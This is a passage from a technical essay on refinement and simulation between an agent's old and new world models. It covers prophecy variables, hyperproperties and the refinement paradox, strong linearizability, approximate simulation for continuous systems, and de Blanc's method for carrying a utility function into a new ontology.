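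In *Prophecies all the Way*, Winter and Zimmermann (2025) describe a repair in which the attacker must make binding commitments about later moves. In our example, the attacker would announce on entry whether b will come next, and would lose if it broke that promise, so the defender could choose the right branch. One commitment at the start is not always enough, so the attacker may have to make new ones with every move.

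Winter and Zimmermann study finite models and properties that relate several traces. Trace inclusion is one such property: *for every* trace of M, *there is* a trace of N that looks the same. Raven Beutner and Bernd Finkbeiner had already shown that, for properties of this form, a finite set of yes-or-no commitments always makes the game complete. Winter and Zimmermann extend the result to properties that alternate between "for every" and "there is" any number of times. Their game has several defenders, each of whom may see only the traces that come before their own in the property, and the commitments must not reveal anything about the other traces. Preventing such leaks requires complementing automata on infinite words, a notoriously difficult step that the simpler games avoid.

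*Verifying Asynchronous Hyperproperties in Reactive Systems* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2025) extends the game to traces that run at different speeds. At each turn, the defender can let a trace advance or make it pause. This covers refinement between models that take different numbers of steps, such as C4 and the corridor with the warm-up. No algorithm can decide all properties of this kind, even for finite models, so the game cannot prove some that are true. Beutner and Finkbeiner identify several classes in which it can prove every true property, and they built a prototype for finite models.

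### Which old state is the agent in?

Let M be an agent's new model and N its old one, and suppose the agent's goal is a utility function on the states of N. The method used to prove refinement determines whether the agent can tell the utility of its current state.

A refinement mapping assigns each new state exactly one old state, so the utility carries over directly. If the mapping needs a history variable, the agent has to keep a record, which it can do because everything in the record has already happened. A forward simulation without a history variable may relate a new state to several old states. Any of these can match whatever happens next, so the agent can pick one and follow it, as it did when it carried a winning strategy across an alternating simulation. If the old states have different utilities, someone still has to decide which one to follow, but later events will not overturn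 the choice.

With a backward simulation, the utility of a state in the new model may depend on what the agent does next. Suppose the agent's old model was ab + ac, with a utility of 10 for w1 and 0 for w3, and its new model is a(b+c). After entering, the agent is in v1. If it moves right next, the matching path in the old model went through w1, and if it goes back out, the path went through w3. If it stands still from now on, both paths remain possible forever. So v1 has no utility of its own, although the agent knows exactly where it is. A prophecy variable p gives v1 a value in the proof, but the agent can't observe p.

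It can still score some plans. Just after entry, "enter and then move right" is worth 10, because the plan determines which of b and c happens. "Enter and wait" is worth something between 0 and 10, and an average would need probabilities for b and c, which neither model has. But the meaning of the utility may have changed. In the old model, how the entry went determined whether the agent arrived in w1, and the designer may have valued w1 as good luck. In the new model, if the agent chooses between b and c, it can earn the 10 after entering by moving right.

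None of this affects a goal that depends only on the actions and readings along a path, because matching paths have the same actions and readings. A designer who can find only a backward simulation could try to restate the goal in terms of actions and readings.

Another option is to postpone the commitment, as Lamport and Merz do for the reader and its registers. They write an intermediate model that stores a list of all the results the read could still return, and picks one only when the read ends. The algorithm refines this model without prophecy, which is needed only to show that the intermediate model refines the original one. For the agent in the corridor, the intermediate model would have a single state for "w1 or w3", and the agent would know on entry that it was in that state. But the old utility function has no value for "w1 or w3", so the designer would have to choose a value for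 it.

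## Secrecy and probability: goals that refinement can destroy

Refinement preserves any goal that each behaviour must meet on its own, but some goals depend on a model's behaviours taken together. Whether an observer can work out a secret depends on which other behaviours would have looked the same, and expected utility depends on how likely each behaviour is. A refinement can violate either kind of goal just by removing behaviours, even though the looser model allowed every behaviour that remains.

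### A secret that refinement gives away

Let N be a model with a secret bit h that is fixed from the start. Whatever h is, N can output either 0 or 1, so an observer who sees only the output can't tell what h is.

Let M be the same model except that it always outputs h. If we pair each state of M with the same state of N, N can match every step of M, so M ≼ N. But an observer who knows how M works can now read the secret off the output. Written as pairs of secret and output, the runs are:

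- in N: (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1)
- in M: (0, 0) and (1, 1)

Both models have the run (0, 0). In N, this run doesn't reveal the secret, because an outside observer can't distinguish it from (1, 0). M no longer has (1, 0), so an observer of M can rule that run out.

The corridor has the same problem. Suppose a listener knows that the agent starts at the left end and only moves right, and can hear each move. After two or more moves in C3, the agent may be in the middle or at the right end, so the listener can't tell whether it has arrived. In C5, which refines C3, the agent arrives on its fourth move, so the listener can tell by counting moves.

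Researchers call the loss of secrecy under refinement the refinement paradox. *Preserving Information Flow Properties under Refinement* (Mantel, 2001) cites a 1989 discussion of it by Jacob, which already treated refinement as the removal of traces. In *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, McLean showed that no list of acceptable traces can define this kind of secrecy. A system with secret inputs and public outputs that allows every possible trace is secure, because any public behaviour is compatible with any secret one. If "secure" meant that all of a system's traces are on some list, the list would have to contain every trace. Every system would then count as secure, even one that copies each secret input to the next public output.

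### Which hyperproperties survive

McLean concluded that secrecy is a property of sets of traces. Clarkson and Schneider turned this into a general theory in *Hyperproperties* (2009). A trace property is a set of traces, and a system has the property if all its traces are in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of *sets* of traces, and a system has it if the system's whole set of traces is one of those sets.

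The hyperproperties that still hold after any removal of traces are exactly those closed under subsets, meaning that if a set of traces is acceptable, so is every subset of it. They include all trace properties and some secrecy goals. One such goal is observational determinism, which requires that if two runs look the same to the observer at the start, they look the same throughout. Two runs are enough to prove a violation, so removing runs can't create one.

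Generalized noninterference is not closed under subsets. It requires that for any two traces, a third combines the secret inputs of the first with the public events of the second. In our example, (0, 0) and (1, 1) require (0, 1), which N has and M lacks. Winter and Zimmermann write this goal as a formula that begins "for all traces, for all traces, there is a trace". Removing traces can break the goal by removing the trace that must exist, but it can't break a goal that only uses "for all". Adding traces can also break generalized noninterference, since a new trace may require another that the model doesn't have. So the goal may hold in one model and fail in the other, whichever of the two is the refinement.

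A hyperproperty depends only on a model's set of traces, so two models with the same traces satisfy the same hyperproperties. If neither model can stop, mutual simulation ensures that they have the same traces and therefore preserves every hyperproperty. It does not preserve the goal "success always remains possible", because that goal also depends on which options are open after each step.

N fails observational determinism even before refinement, because its output can vary while the observer's view of the start stays the same. Ruling out such variation makes observational determinism safe under refinement but also restrictive. Clarkson and Schneider point out that visible variation can be harmless, for example when it comes from a scheduler that secrets can't influence.

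### Secrecy that depends on an open decision

We might also doubt that N was ever secure. *A probabilistic approach to information hiding* quotes Roscoe's remark that it would take a "high order of sophistry" to call a process secure if it may behave insecurely. Whether he is right about N depends on why N has two possible outputs. If the designer has not yet decided how to choose the output, the secret was never safe, because the designer could still choose to copy h. The listener in C3 is in this position, because C3 leaves out the corridor's length, which any real corridor has. If the output really is unpredictable, N is secure, and M is a bad refinement because it removes the unpredictability.

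In the second case, the designer can mark both outputs as must steps in a modal transition system. M then fails the check because it lacks two of the required steps. But this only guarantees that each output is possible. An implementation that outputs h 99% of the time and the opposite bit 1% of the time would still pass. If both values of h were equally likely beforehand, an observer who sees a 1 can be 99% sure that h is 1.

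A refinement can also leak a secret through a seemingly unrelated decision. In Mantel's example, two visible events x and y and one hidden event each happen at most once, in any order. A designer then allows y only after x or after the hidden event. An observer who sees y without x now knows that the hidden event has happened. Mantel's refinement operators repair such changes automatically, either by removing more behaviour or by keeping some that the designer wanted to remove. Here, the first repair would allow y only after x, and the second would leave y possible from the start. Kammüller (2024), in *Security Engineering in IIIf, Part II*, still describes refining secure information flow as an "old difficult task".

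### Expected utility under nondeterminism

Suppose the agent is in the middle state of C3 and makes one move right. It gets a utility of 1 if it reaches the right end and 0 if it stays in the middle. If it reaches the right end with probability p, its expected utility is also p. C3 does not specify p, so the move has no expected utility until something determines which outcome occurs, or how often.

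A refinement can settle this either way. In the corridor with a single sticky middle cell, the agent always stays where it is and gets 0. In an ordinary three-cell corridor, it always arrives and gets 1. C3 simulates both corridors. A designer who assumed that the two outcomes were equally likely would expect ½, and the simulation check would not reveal that the true value in the sticky corridor is 0. Both ½ and 0 are within the earlier bounds, but the ½ comes from an assumption that is not part of C3.

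If the outcome is a fair coin toss, the model should include the probabilities. The simulation relation for Markov chains then excludes the sticky corridor, because the corridor stays in the middle with probability 1, while staying there has probability only ½ under the coin toss.

Requirements on averages over runs can fail under refinement for the same reason. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a service whose mean response time over all runs must be at most one second. Suppose it has four equally weighted runs, with response times of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 2 seconds. The mean is 0.8 seconds. A refinement that keeps only the slowest run adds no new runs but raises the mean to 2 seconds.

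### A correct component that changes the odds

Including the probabilities is not enough if another part of the model is still nondeterministic. Concurrent programs often combine random choices with a scheduler, which determines which process takes the next step. To be safe, programmers assume that an adversary controls the scheduler.

Programmers usually reason about shared memory as if it were atomic, with each read or write happening at a single instant. But an operation may take several steps, and other operations can happen between those steps. An implementation is *linearizable* if its results could always have occurred with each operation happening at a single instant between its start and its end. Linearizability is the standard test of correctness, and it amounts to trace inclusion.

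*Linearizable Implementations Do Not Suffice for Randomized Distributed Computation* (Golab, Higham and Woelfel, 2011) showed that a linearizable implementation can still change the probabilities of outcomes. In one of its examples, a register starts with the value 1. A writer writes 2, then tosses a fair coin to choose 0 or 2, and writes the result. A reader reads the register once, and the adversary tries to minimize the expected value of the read.

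If the register is atomic, the adversary can't get the expected value of the read below 1. A read before both writes returns 1, a read between them returns 2, and a read after both returns 0 or 2 with equal probability.

The implementation stores the value in three bits, numbered 0 to 2, and the lowest bit that is set gives the value. To write v, the writer sets bit v and then clears the lower bits. The reader searches upwards until it finds a set bit, then checks the lower bits again on the way down in case one has changed. The adversary proceeds as follows:

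1. The reader searches upwards, finds bit 0 clear and bit 1 set, and pauses.
2. The writer writes 2, tosses the coin and writes the result.
3. The reader resumes and checks bit 0 again.

If the coin gave 0, bit 0 is now set and the reader returns 0, as if it had read after both writes. If the coin gave 2, bit 0 is still clear and the reader returns 1, as if it had read before both. Each run is correct by itself, but the expected value is now ½. The adversary did not need to see the coin, because it used the same schedule in both cases.

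Refinement can damage more than averages. Hadzilacos, Hu and Toueg (2020) proved in *On Linearizability and the Termination of Randomized Algorithms* that a randomised algorithm that terminates with probability 1 when its registers are atomic may lose this guarantee when they are only linearizable.

### Strong linearizability and forward simulation

In the register example, the read's place in the order depends on a coin toss that happens after the read has begun. Golab and colleagues rule this out with *strong linearizability*, which requires the order of operations to be settled as the run unfolds. Later events may add operations to the end of the order, but they can't insert one earlier or rearrange those already there. The register fails this test because the first write is complete when the coin is tossed and must already have its place. The read has to come before that write if the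 coin gives 2 and after it if the coin gives 0.

Golab and colleagues proved that strong linearizability gives no extra power to an adversary that sees each coin toss as it happens. They also proved that no similarly general condition exists for a weaker adversary that can't intervene between a coin toss and the same process's next operation.

Attiya and Enea (2019), in *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context*, connected this to simulation. In their model, a scheduler fixes every step of the shared object but not the program's own choices, such as coin tosses and secret inputs. One object *strongly refines* another if, for every program and every scheduler for the first object, some scheduler for the second produces the same set of observations for the program. They proved that strong refinement preserves all hyperproperties, including those about probabilities, and that it holds exactly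 when there is a forward simulation from the first object to the second. If the second object is atomic, strong refinement is the same as strong linearizability.

A scheduler for the looser object can follow a forward simulation as the run unfolds, but with a backward simulation it may not be able to place an earlier step until it knows the result of a later coin toss.

The equivalence needs a correction for infinite runs. *On Strong Observational Refinement and Forward Simulation* (Derrick, Doherty and colleagues, 2021) describes a shared counter that makes a thread start again if another thread begins an attempt before it has finished. A scheduler can alternate two threads so that neither ever finishes. A forward simulation to an atomic counter still exists, because the atomic counter can match each failed attempt by staying in the same state, as C4 did with the endless warm-up. Derrick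 and colleagues add a condition that prevents the looser object from doing this forever, and prove that the simulation then preserves hyperproperties.

According to *Using Linearizable Objects in Randomized Concurrent Programs* (Welch, 2022), strong linearizability is impossible for multi-writer registers in message-passing systems, although many existing implementations can be modified to approximate the probabilities obtained with atomic objects. Attiya and Enea suggest choosing a specification looser than an atomic one. For a reader of several registers, this could be a model like the earlier one that postpones choosing the result until the read ends. Hyperproperties proved with that model carry over to the usual implementation.

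### Why this does not contradict the secrecy example

The pairing of M with N is a forward simulation, yet M leaks the secret. This is consistent with Attiya and Enea's theorem because they count a hyperproperty as satisfied only if it holds under *every* scheduler. If the program supplies h in N and the scheduler chooses the output, one possible scheduler copies h, and N then behaves exactly like M. N therefore never satisfied the secrecy goal in their sense, so refining N to M did not destroy it. Clarkson and Schneider instead judge all of N's runs together, including those in which the output differs from h.

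Attiya and Enea also give an example in which the secret really is safe before refinement. Two threads put 0 and then 1 on a shared stack, and each later takes one item off. A third thread waits for both numbers to be on the stack, adds a 2, and reads a secret bit. If the stack is atomic, no scheduler can make the first thread's item always equal the secret. An item taken before the third thread reads the secret can't depend on it, and one taken afterwards is 2 or 1, so it can't equal a secret of 0.

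In a well-known linearizable stack, a thread removing an item first records where the top is and then searches downwards. A scheduler can pause both threads after they have recorded the top but before the 2 is pushed. Once the third thread has read the secret, whichever paused thread resumes earlier gets 1 and the other gets 0, so the scheduler can choose the order that makes the first thread's item equal the secret. Since the atomic stack doesn't leak the secret under any scheduler, the theorem implies that there is no forward simulation from this stack to the atomic one.

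Expected utility can be treated the same way. If expected utility must be at least ½ under every scheduler, C3 already fails, since one scheduler always keeps the agent in the middle. But if the lowest expected utility over all schedulers is ½ in the looser model, strong refinement guarantees at least ½ in the refined model.

### Judging one behaviour at a time

Refinement preserves a goal if each complete behaviour can be judged acceptable or not without knowing the others, and the goal is that all behaviours are acceptable. Otherwise the goal may be at risk, and the next question is what information is needed beyond a single behaviour.

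| Goal | What the inspector needs | Safe when behaviours disappear? |
|---|---|---|
| Never enter a bad state | one behaviour | yes |
| Mean response time of at most one second within each run | one behaviour | yes |
| Runs that start alike look alike to the observer | two behaviours | yes |
| Every output is possible with every secret | whether certain other behaviours exist | no |
| Expected utility of at least ½ | all behaviours and their probabilities | no |

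A designer can sometimes replace a goal from the bottom of the table with a stricter one from the top. For example, a limit on every response time still holds after refinement, and it also limits the mean over all runs.

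## Approximate simulation for continuous models

All the relations so far require paired states to have equal labels. That suits readings such as "left end", but it is too strict for models whose states are real numbers. Suppose an agent's position x changes at each step to

x′ = 0.5x + u,

where u is a number that the agent chooses. (A spring that pulls the agent halfway back to 0 would have this effect.) A simpler model applies the same formula and rounds the result to a multiple of 0.1. If both start at 0 and the agent chooses u = 0.04, the position becomes 0.04 and the rounded model stays at 0. Exact simulation fails at this first step, although few goals depend on a difference of 0.04.

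An exact relation can allow for such errors only if the simpler model has extra variables or states to represent them. Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, point out that this requirement limits how small the simpler model can be. They instead let the observations of the two models differ by a bounded amount.

### Matching within a tolerance

Suppose we can measure the distance between any two observations. A relation R between the states of M and the states of N is an approximate simulation with precision ε if every pair (s, t) in R meets two conditions:

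1. The observations in s and t are at most ε apart.
2. For every step in M from s to some s′ under an action a, N has a step from t to some t′ under the same action, and (s′, t′) is again in R.

N simulates M with precision ε if R also pairs each initial state of M with an initial state of N. When ε = 0, this is the exact relation. By the earlier argument about paths, every path of M has a matching path in N with the same actions and with observations that never differ by more than ε.

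If the sensor in C4 and C5 reports the cell number, we can pair each cell i of C4 with cells i and i + 1 of C5. A move right from (4, 4) leads to (4, 5), because only C4 has a wall to the right of cell 4, and a move left from (1, 2) leads to (1, 1). All other moves preserve the difference between the cell numbers. So C4 and C5 simulate each other with a precision of one cell, although neither simulates the other exactly.

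This doesn't help an agent that wants to stand at the right end, since stopping one cell short misses its goal. A small ε is useful only if states that are close together are also about equally good. Choosing the distance can therefore determine the result in advance, just as choosing the state labels can.

Errors also add up over a series of model changes. If N simulates M with precision ε and P simulates N with precision δ, then P simulates M with precision ε + δ, and in general no better precision is guaranteed. A chain of exact simulations is still exact, but an agent that changes its model ten times, with a precision of 0.1 each time, may end up with an error of 1.

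### Simulation functions

To find ε for the rounded model, let e be the gap between the position x and the rounded state q. Both models use the same u, so the formula halves the gap, and rounding then adds at most 0.05:

e′ ≤ 0.5e + 0.05.

If e is at most 0.1, then e′ is at most 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1. So the pairs at most 0.1 apart form an approximate simulation, and ε = 0.1 is enough at every step. No smaller ε works for all inputs. If the agent chooses u = 0.049 at every step, the rounded model stays at 0 while the position approaches 0.098, and values of u closer to 0.05 bring the gap closer to 0.1.

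The result depends on the factor 0.5. The table shows how large the gap can become with other factors if it starts at zero.

| Steps | x′ = 0.5x + u | x′ = x + u | x′ = 2x + u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.097 | 0.25 | 1.55 |
| 10 | just under 0.1 | 0.5 | 51 |
| 20 | just under 0.1 | 1 | about 52,000 |

If a goal allows a gap of up to 1, the agent can rely on the rounded model for 20 steps with factor 1, but for only 4 steps with factor 2. Halving the grid spacing would add 20 steps with factor 1 but only one with factor 2.

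In larger models, the gap between observations may not reveal what happens next. Two cars can be in the same place and have very different speeds. A simulation function V therefore assigns a number to each pair of states, and this number can also take account of hidden differences such as speed. Girard and Pappas require two things of it:

- V(s, t) is at least as large as the gap between the observations in s and t.
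- For every step from s to some s′, N has a step from t under the same action to some t′ with V(s′, t′) ≤ V(s, t).

The pairs with V(s, t) ≤ ε then form an approximate simulation with precision ε. In the rounding example, the larger of the gap and 0.1 is a simulation function, but the gap alone is not, because it can grow from 0 to 0.05.

For finite models, a numerical version of the deletion procedure computes the smallest simulation function. It starts with the gap for each pair and raises a pair's number whenever M has a step for which every step N can take in response leads to a pair with a higher number. With infinitely many states, the procedure may never finish, so engineers usually guess a form for V and check the two conditions.

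In continuous time there is no next step, so the second condition is about the rate at which V changes. Let x₁ and x₂ be the states of M and N, and let u₁ and u₂ be inputs that can vary within fixed limits. The models specify how fast the states change, dx₁/dt = f₁(x₁, u₁) and dx₂/dt = f₂(x₂, u₂), and the observations are g₁(x₁) and g₂(x₂). Girard, Julius and Pappas (2007), in *Approximate Simulation Relations for Hybrid Systems*, require that for all x₁ and x₂

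V(x₁, x₂) ≥ |g₁(x₁) − g₂(x₂)| and

sup over u₁ of inf over u₂ of [∂V/∂x₁ · f₁(x₁, u₁) + ∂V/∂x₂ · f₂(x₂, u₂)] ≤ 0.

The expression in brackets is the rate of change of V. Its first term comes from the motion of M and its second from the motion of N. The sup over u₁ takes the worst case over M's inputs, and the inf over u₂ takes N's best response. So whatever the input to M, u₂ can be chosen to keep V from growing. This choice may depend on u₁, like the defender's move in the matching game. Control is harder when the input must be chosen before the disturbance is known.

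For example, suppose dx₁/dt = −x₁ + u₁ and dx₂/dt = −x₂ + u₂, so each state drifts back to 0 when its input is zero, and suppose both inputs have the same bounds. If N uses u₂ = u₁, the distance |x₁ − x₂| shrinks towards zero.

Girard and colleagues also treat systems that switch between modes, such as a room whose heater turns on and off. A jump in the state at a switch can enlarge the gap, and the gap may grow each time the system returns to the same mode. This repeated growth does not occur if the jumps never increase V, or if the state after a jump does not depend on the state before it.

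### Planning with a margin

Suppose the agent plans with the rounded model and must keep its position below 10. The position may be up to 0.1 higher than the model's state, so the plan must keep the model below 9.9. In general, the designer enlarges the unsafe region by ε. If N never enters the enlarged region, M never enters the original one.

When the goal is to reach a region, the designer shrinks the region by 0.1 at each end, so "reach at least 5" becomes "reach at least 5.1". A target interval narrower than 0.2 shrinks to nothing. The designer then can't use the rounded model to guarantee that the agent will hit the target, and needs a finer grid.

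Girard and Pappas tried the method on a linear system with 100 variables, in which small differences grow in 6 directions and die out in the other 94. They first kept only the 6 growing directions. The full system was safe, but the error bound for this smaller model was too large to prove it. A model with 10 variables was accurate enough. Computing its error bound and reachable states took about 4 seconds, while computing the reachable states of the full system took 51. The 6-variable model might have been enough if the system had stayed further from the unsafe region.

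A utility needs a similar adjustment. Suppose the agent receives a reward at each step, and the reward has a slope of at most 1, so that moving by some distance changes it by no more than that distance. With ε = 0.1, the two models then disagree by at most 0.1 about each reward. If a reward t steps ahead counts for 0.9ᵗ as much as one now, the total error is at most

0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + … = 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1.

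Discounting can keep the total error finite even when the gap keeps growing. With factor 1, the gap after t steps is at most 0.05t, and the total error is at most 4.5. With factor 2, the gap grows faster than the discount shrinks it, so this argument gives no finite bound.

Without the limit on the slope, a small ε does not guarantee a small total error. Suppose the reward is 1 at positions of 10 or more and 0 elsewhere. If the position stays at 10 and the model's state stays just below it, the rewards differ by 1 at every step, and the total error is 10 however small ε is.

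### Correcting the gap along the way

So far the agent has applied exactly the inputs it planned, but it can do better if it can see its position. With x′ = 2x + u, for example, the gap could double at each step under the planned inputs. Suppose the agent instead applies u − 1.5(x − q) when the plan for the rounded model calls for u. The gap x − q then becomes 2(x − q) − 1.5(x − q) = 0.5(x − q), so e′ ≤ 0.5e + 0.05 and ε = 0.1 is enough again.

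In engineering, an interface function is a rule that turns planned inputs into applied ones. The underlying relation, approximate alternating simulation, has the same order of choices as the exact version, but paired states need only have observations within ε of each other. The agent has to know x exactly, and its motor needs reserve power, here enough for corrections of up to 0.15.

A real system can't always follow the simple model's plan. In an example from *Hierarchical Control for Continuous-time Systems via General Approximate Alternating Simulation Relations*, the simple model sets a vehicle's velocity directly, while the real vehicle can only accelerate within limits. Suppose the model switches instantly from 1 metre per second forwards to 1 metre per second backwards. A vehicle that can change its velocity by only 1 metre per second each second needs two seconds to match the new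 velocity, and in that time the gap between their positions shifts by 2 metres. ε would have to be large to cover all plans.

To fix this, the paper includes the planned input in the relation, so that states are paired only for inputs the vehicle can handle. The new relation also requires only that the vehicle can follow *some* continuation of the plan, whereas the usual one requires that it can follow every continuation. Some pairs of models satisfy the new relation at a precision where they fail the usual one, but the planner has to avoid changes that are too abrupt.

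In a feedback refinement relation, the agent makes exactly the move that was planned, so it doesn't need to know the exact state. *Quantitative Implementation Strategies for Safety Controllers* (2017) uses the most common relation of this kind, which divides the state space into cells and pairs each real state with the cell that contains it. The model must then include every cell that a move might lead to.

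For x′ = 2x + u, let the cells be 0.1 wide and centred on multiples of 0.1. One step stretches a cell to twice its width, so if u is a multiple of 0.1, the result touches three cells. An agent in the cell around q can choose u = −2q, which takes it to the cell around −0.1, 0 or 0.1, and it can do the same from there. Its position stays within 0.1 of 0 from then on, even though each step doubles any deviation. Errors do not build up because the agent reads off a new cell at every step, and it never needs to know where in the cell it is. Reissig and colleagues note that the relation does not require a distance between states.

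Such a model may be too pessimistic. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, stress that a controller may still exist for the real system even if the planner finds none for the model. The rounded model of x′ = 0.5x + u is more informative, because the rounded and original models each follow the other to within 0.1. If no plan works in the rounded model even after we loosen the goal by 0.1, no plan works in the real system.

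Both methods need a grid, and its size grows quickly with the number of variables. Positions from −10 to 10 at a spacing of 0.1 give 201 states. Three variables with this range and spacing give about 8 million, and five give about 330 billion.

### Learning a simulation function from data

Researchers have recently begun to learn simulation functions from data, without building a finite model of the larger system or knowing its equations. In *Stochastic Neural Simulation Relations for Control Transfer*, Nadali, Trivedi and Zamani (2025) transferred a controller from a vehicle model with three variables to one with five. They trained one neural network as V and another as the interface function.

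A network that meets the conditions on its training data might violate them elsewhere. Nadali and colleagues therefore train on a grid of sample points until the conditions hold at each point with some margin. They also calculate a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the quantities in the conditions can change between points. If every state is within a distance r of a sample point, these quantities can differ from their sampled values by at most L · r. A margin larger than L · r therefore ensures the conditions hold everywhere.

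Both vehicles are subject to random noise, so V only has to avoid growing on average. If V is at least c whenever the gap is ε or more, the probability that the gap ever reaches ε is at most the starting value of V divided by c. For the vehicles, the calculation gave a probability of at least 0.9287, with 99% confidence, that the outputs never differ by more than 1. In 52 of 10,000 test runs, or about 0.5%, the outputs differed by more than 1, well within the 7% that the bound allows.

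The 99% confidence level is less secure than the test results. It is meant to cover the error from estimating averages with a limited number of random draws, but the proof bounds this error for one pair of states at a time, and the conditions have to hold for all pairs at once. The proof also treats every combination of a draw for one vehicle with a draw for the other as an independent sample, although many combinations share a draw. The true confidence may therefore be lower than 99%.

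Sampling at random instead of on a grid takes far fewer samples but gives a weaker guarantee. According to a formula that Samari and colleagues quote, about 6,800 random samples are enough to fit 11 unknown numbers in a suitably simple problem so that the conditions fail for at most 1% of states, with a one in ten billion chance that this bound is wrong. But the 1% refers to states drawn in the same way as the samples, so an agent might still spend much of its time in states where the conditions fail. A grid rules out such states, but the two vehicle models have eight variables between them, so even ten points per variable would mean 100 million pairs of states. If the designer knows that the system is linear, a single recorded run can be enough.

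Other work measures the error of one step instead of learning V. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (2025) trains a network to bound the difference between a mathematical model and a detailed simulator for each state and input, and *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) extends this to simulators with noise. Such a bound corresponds to the 0.05 in the rounding example. Someone still has to show that the errors decay over time or that the agent can correct them.

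According to *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026), most methods for learning models that stand in a simulation relation to the real system need measurements of the system's full state. An agent that learns about its surroundings through a few sensors doesn't have those measurements.

### A bound for one direction only

Approximate simulation is still a one-way relation. Let M be the model x′ = 0.5x + u, and let N be x′ = 0.5x + u + d, where d is a gust of wind that can take any value from −1 to 1. N simulates M exactly, because it can match every step with d = 0. M simulates N only with precision 2, because M has no gust term. The gap e between their states satisfies e′ ≤ 0.5e + 1, and a steady gust of 1 brings it arbitrarily close to 2. Girard and Pappas accordingly define a distance that depends on direction, which here is 0 from M to N and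 2 from N to M.

A plan that keeps N below 10 in any wind also keeps M below 10, with no added margin. To guarantee that N stays below 10, a designer who works with M has to keep M below 8. A simulation function that measures how well N can follow M does not give this margin of 2, because it does not measure how well M can follow N.

The same is true of utilities. If N simulates M with precision 0.1 and the rewards are as before, the earlier bounds widen by 1 on each side:

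worst(N) − 1 ≤ worst(M) ≤ best(M) ≤ best(N) + 1.

As in the trolley example, an agent that plans in N may miss the best plan for M, here because N includes wind that never blows in M. If every plan's value differs by at most 1 between the two models, as it does for x′ = 0.5x + u and its rounded version, then the best plan for one model, when used in the other, is worth at most 2 less than the best plan there.

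Girard and Pappas show that, for deterministic models, the larger of the two one-way distances equals the approximate bisimulation distance. For other models, both one-way distances can be zero while the bisimulation distance is not. For example, C3 and C3+, the version in which the agent may get stuck, simulate each other exactly. But after the agent gets stuck in C3+, the attacker can switch to C3 and move to the right end, while the defender's token stays on a state labeled "middle". Any approximate bisimulation between the two models therefore has a precision of at least the distance from "middle" to "right end".

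## Choosing the direction when a goal is carried to a new model

When an agent replaces model C4 with C5, its goal is still stated in C4. De Blanc, who posed the problem of carrying the goal to the new model, does not choose one direction but looks for a map from the new model to the old and another map back, and adds up the errors of both.

### De Blanc's two maps

In his models, each pair of a state and an action has a single probability distribution over next states. For each action a, a matrix T(a) stores these distributions as columns, one per state. A second matrix, A, lists the probabilities of the sensor readings in each state. We write T₀(a) and A₀ for the old model and T₁(a) and A₁ for the new one.

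The first map, φ, sends each new state to a probability distribution over old states. If U is the old utility function, the utility of a new state is the average of U over that distribution. The second map sends each old state to a distribution over new states. He writes it as φ⁻¹, but we can call it ψ because it need not be a true inverse.

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the names of their states. If the models differ only in those names, φ should match their states one-to-one, and if their structures are nearly the same, the match should be nearly one-to-one. He expects the models to be similar in practice because both describe the same reality.

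With a good pair of maps, the agent can use either model to make the other's predictions. It translates a new state with φ, applies the action in the old model, and translates the result back with ψ. The outcome should be close to what T₁(a) predicts directly. De Blanc measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P‖Q), which is the sum of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)) over all outcomes x. It is zero when Q equals P, and it grows as Q gives less probability to outcomes that are likely under P. For matrices, he adds up the divergences of the columns. The maps should minimise this cost:

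Σₐ D(T₁(a) ‖ ψT₀(a)φ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₐ D(T₀(a) ‖ φT₁(a)ψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

The sensor terms follow his verbal explanation because his displayed formula puts an extra map into each term, so the matrix dimensions don't match.

In the forum thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one commenter thought it premature to look for specific algorithms while choosing a model still raises hard philosophical problems. Another asked why de Blanc used this asymmetric divergence. Neither argued for a direction, but the asymmetry affects that choice. D(P‖Q) is infinite if Q rules out something that can happen under P, but it can be finite if Q allows outcomes that P rules out. So to keep the divergence finite in each term, the translated predictions have to allow everything that the other model allows, much as a simulating model has to match every step of the model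 it simulates.

De Blanc ran a hill-climbing program ten times from random starting maps, with C4 as the old model and C5 as the new one. In the best result, φ sends the two ends of C5 to the two ends of C4, cell 2 to cell 2, and cell 4 to cell 3. It sends the middle cell of C5 to cell 2 with probability 0.503 and to cell 3 with probability 0.496. The right end of C5 gets a utility of 1 and every other cell gets 0, as he had hoped.

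The split keeps the cost finite. If φ sent the middle cell only to cell 2 of C4, a move left would lead to the left end of C4. The true result, cell 2 of C5, would then have probability zero unless ψ sometimes sent the left end there. If φ sent the middle cell only to cell 3, a move right would cause the same problem at the right end.

The fit is still rough. A move right from cell 2 of C5 leads to cell 3, but the prediction by way of C4 gives cell 3 a probability of only 0.283 and cell 4 a probability of 0.715. With natural logarithms, the total error is about 6.9. About 5.3 comes from using C4 to predict C5, and most of the rest from using C5 to predict C4. De Blanc observes that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it, which is true of the ends but not of the middle cell of C5. That cell returns to itself with probability 0.276, less than the probability of ending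 up in either neighbour.

The goal of standing at the right end carries over because the sensor identifies both ends. For the harder goal of standing in cell 3 of C4, the same φ gives a utility of 0.496 to the middle cell of C5 and 1 to cell 4. The agent would therefore stand next to the right wall, although nobody has decided that the goal was about that wall.

### Why the fit cannot be exact

No perfect pair of maps exists, so a better search would not have found one. The rank of a matrix is the maximum number of linearly independent columns it has. In C4, a move right can lead to three different cells, so T₀(right) has rank 3. In C5, it can lead to four, so T₁(right) has rank 4. The rank of a product is never larger than the rank of any factor, so ψT₀(right)φ has rank at most 3 and cannot equal T₁(right).

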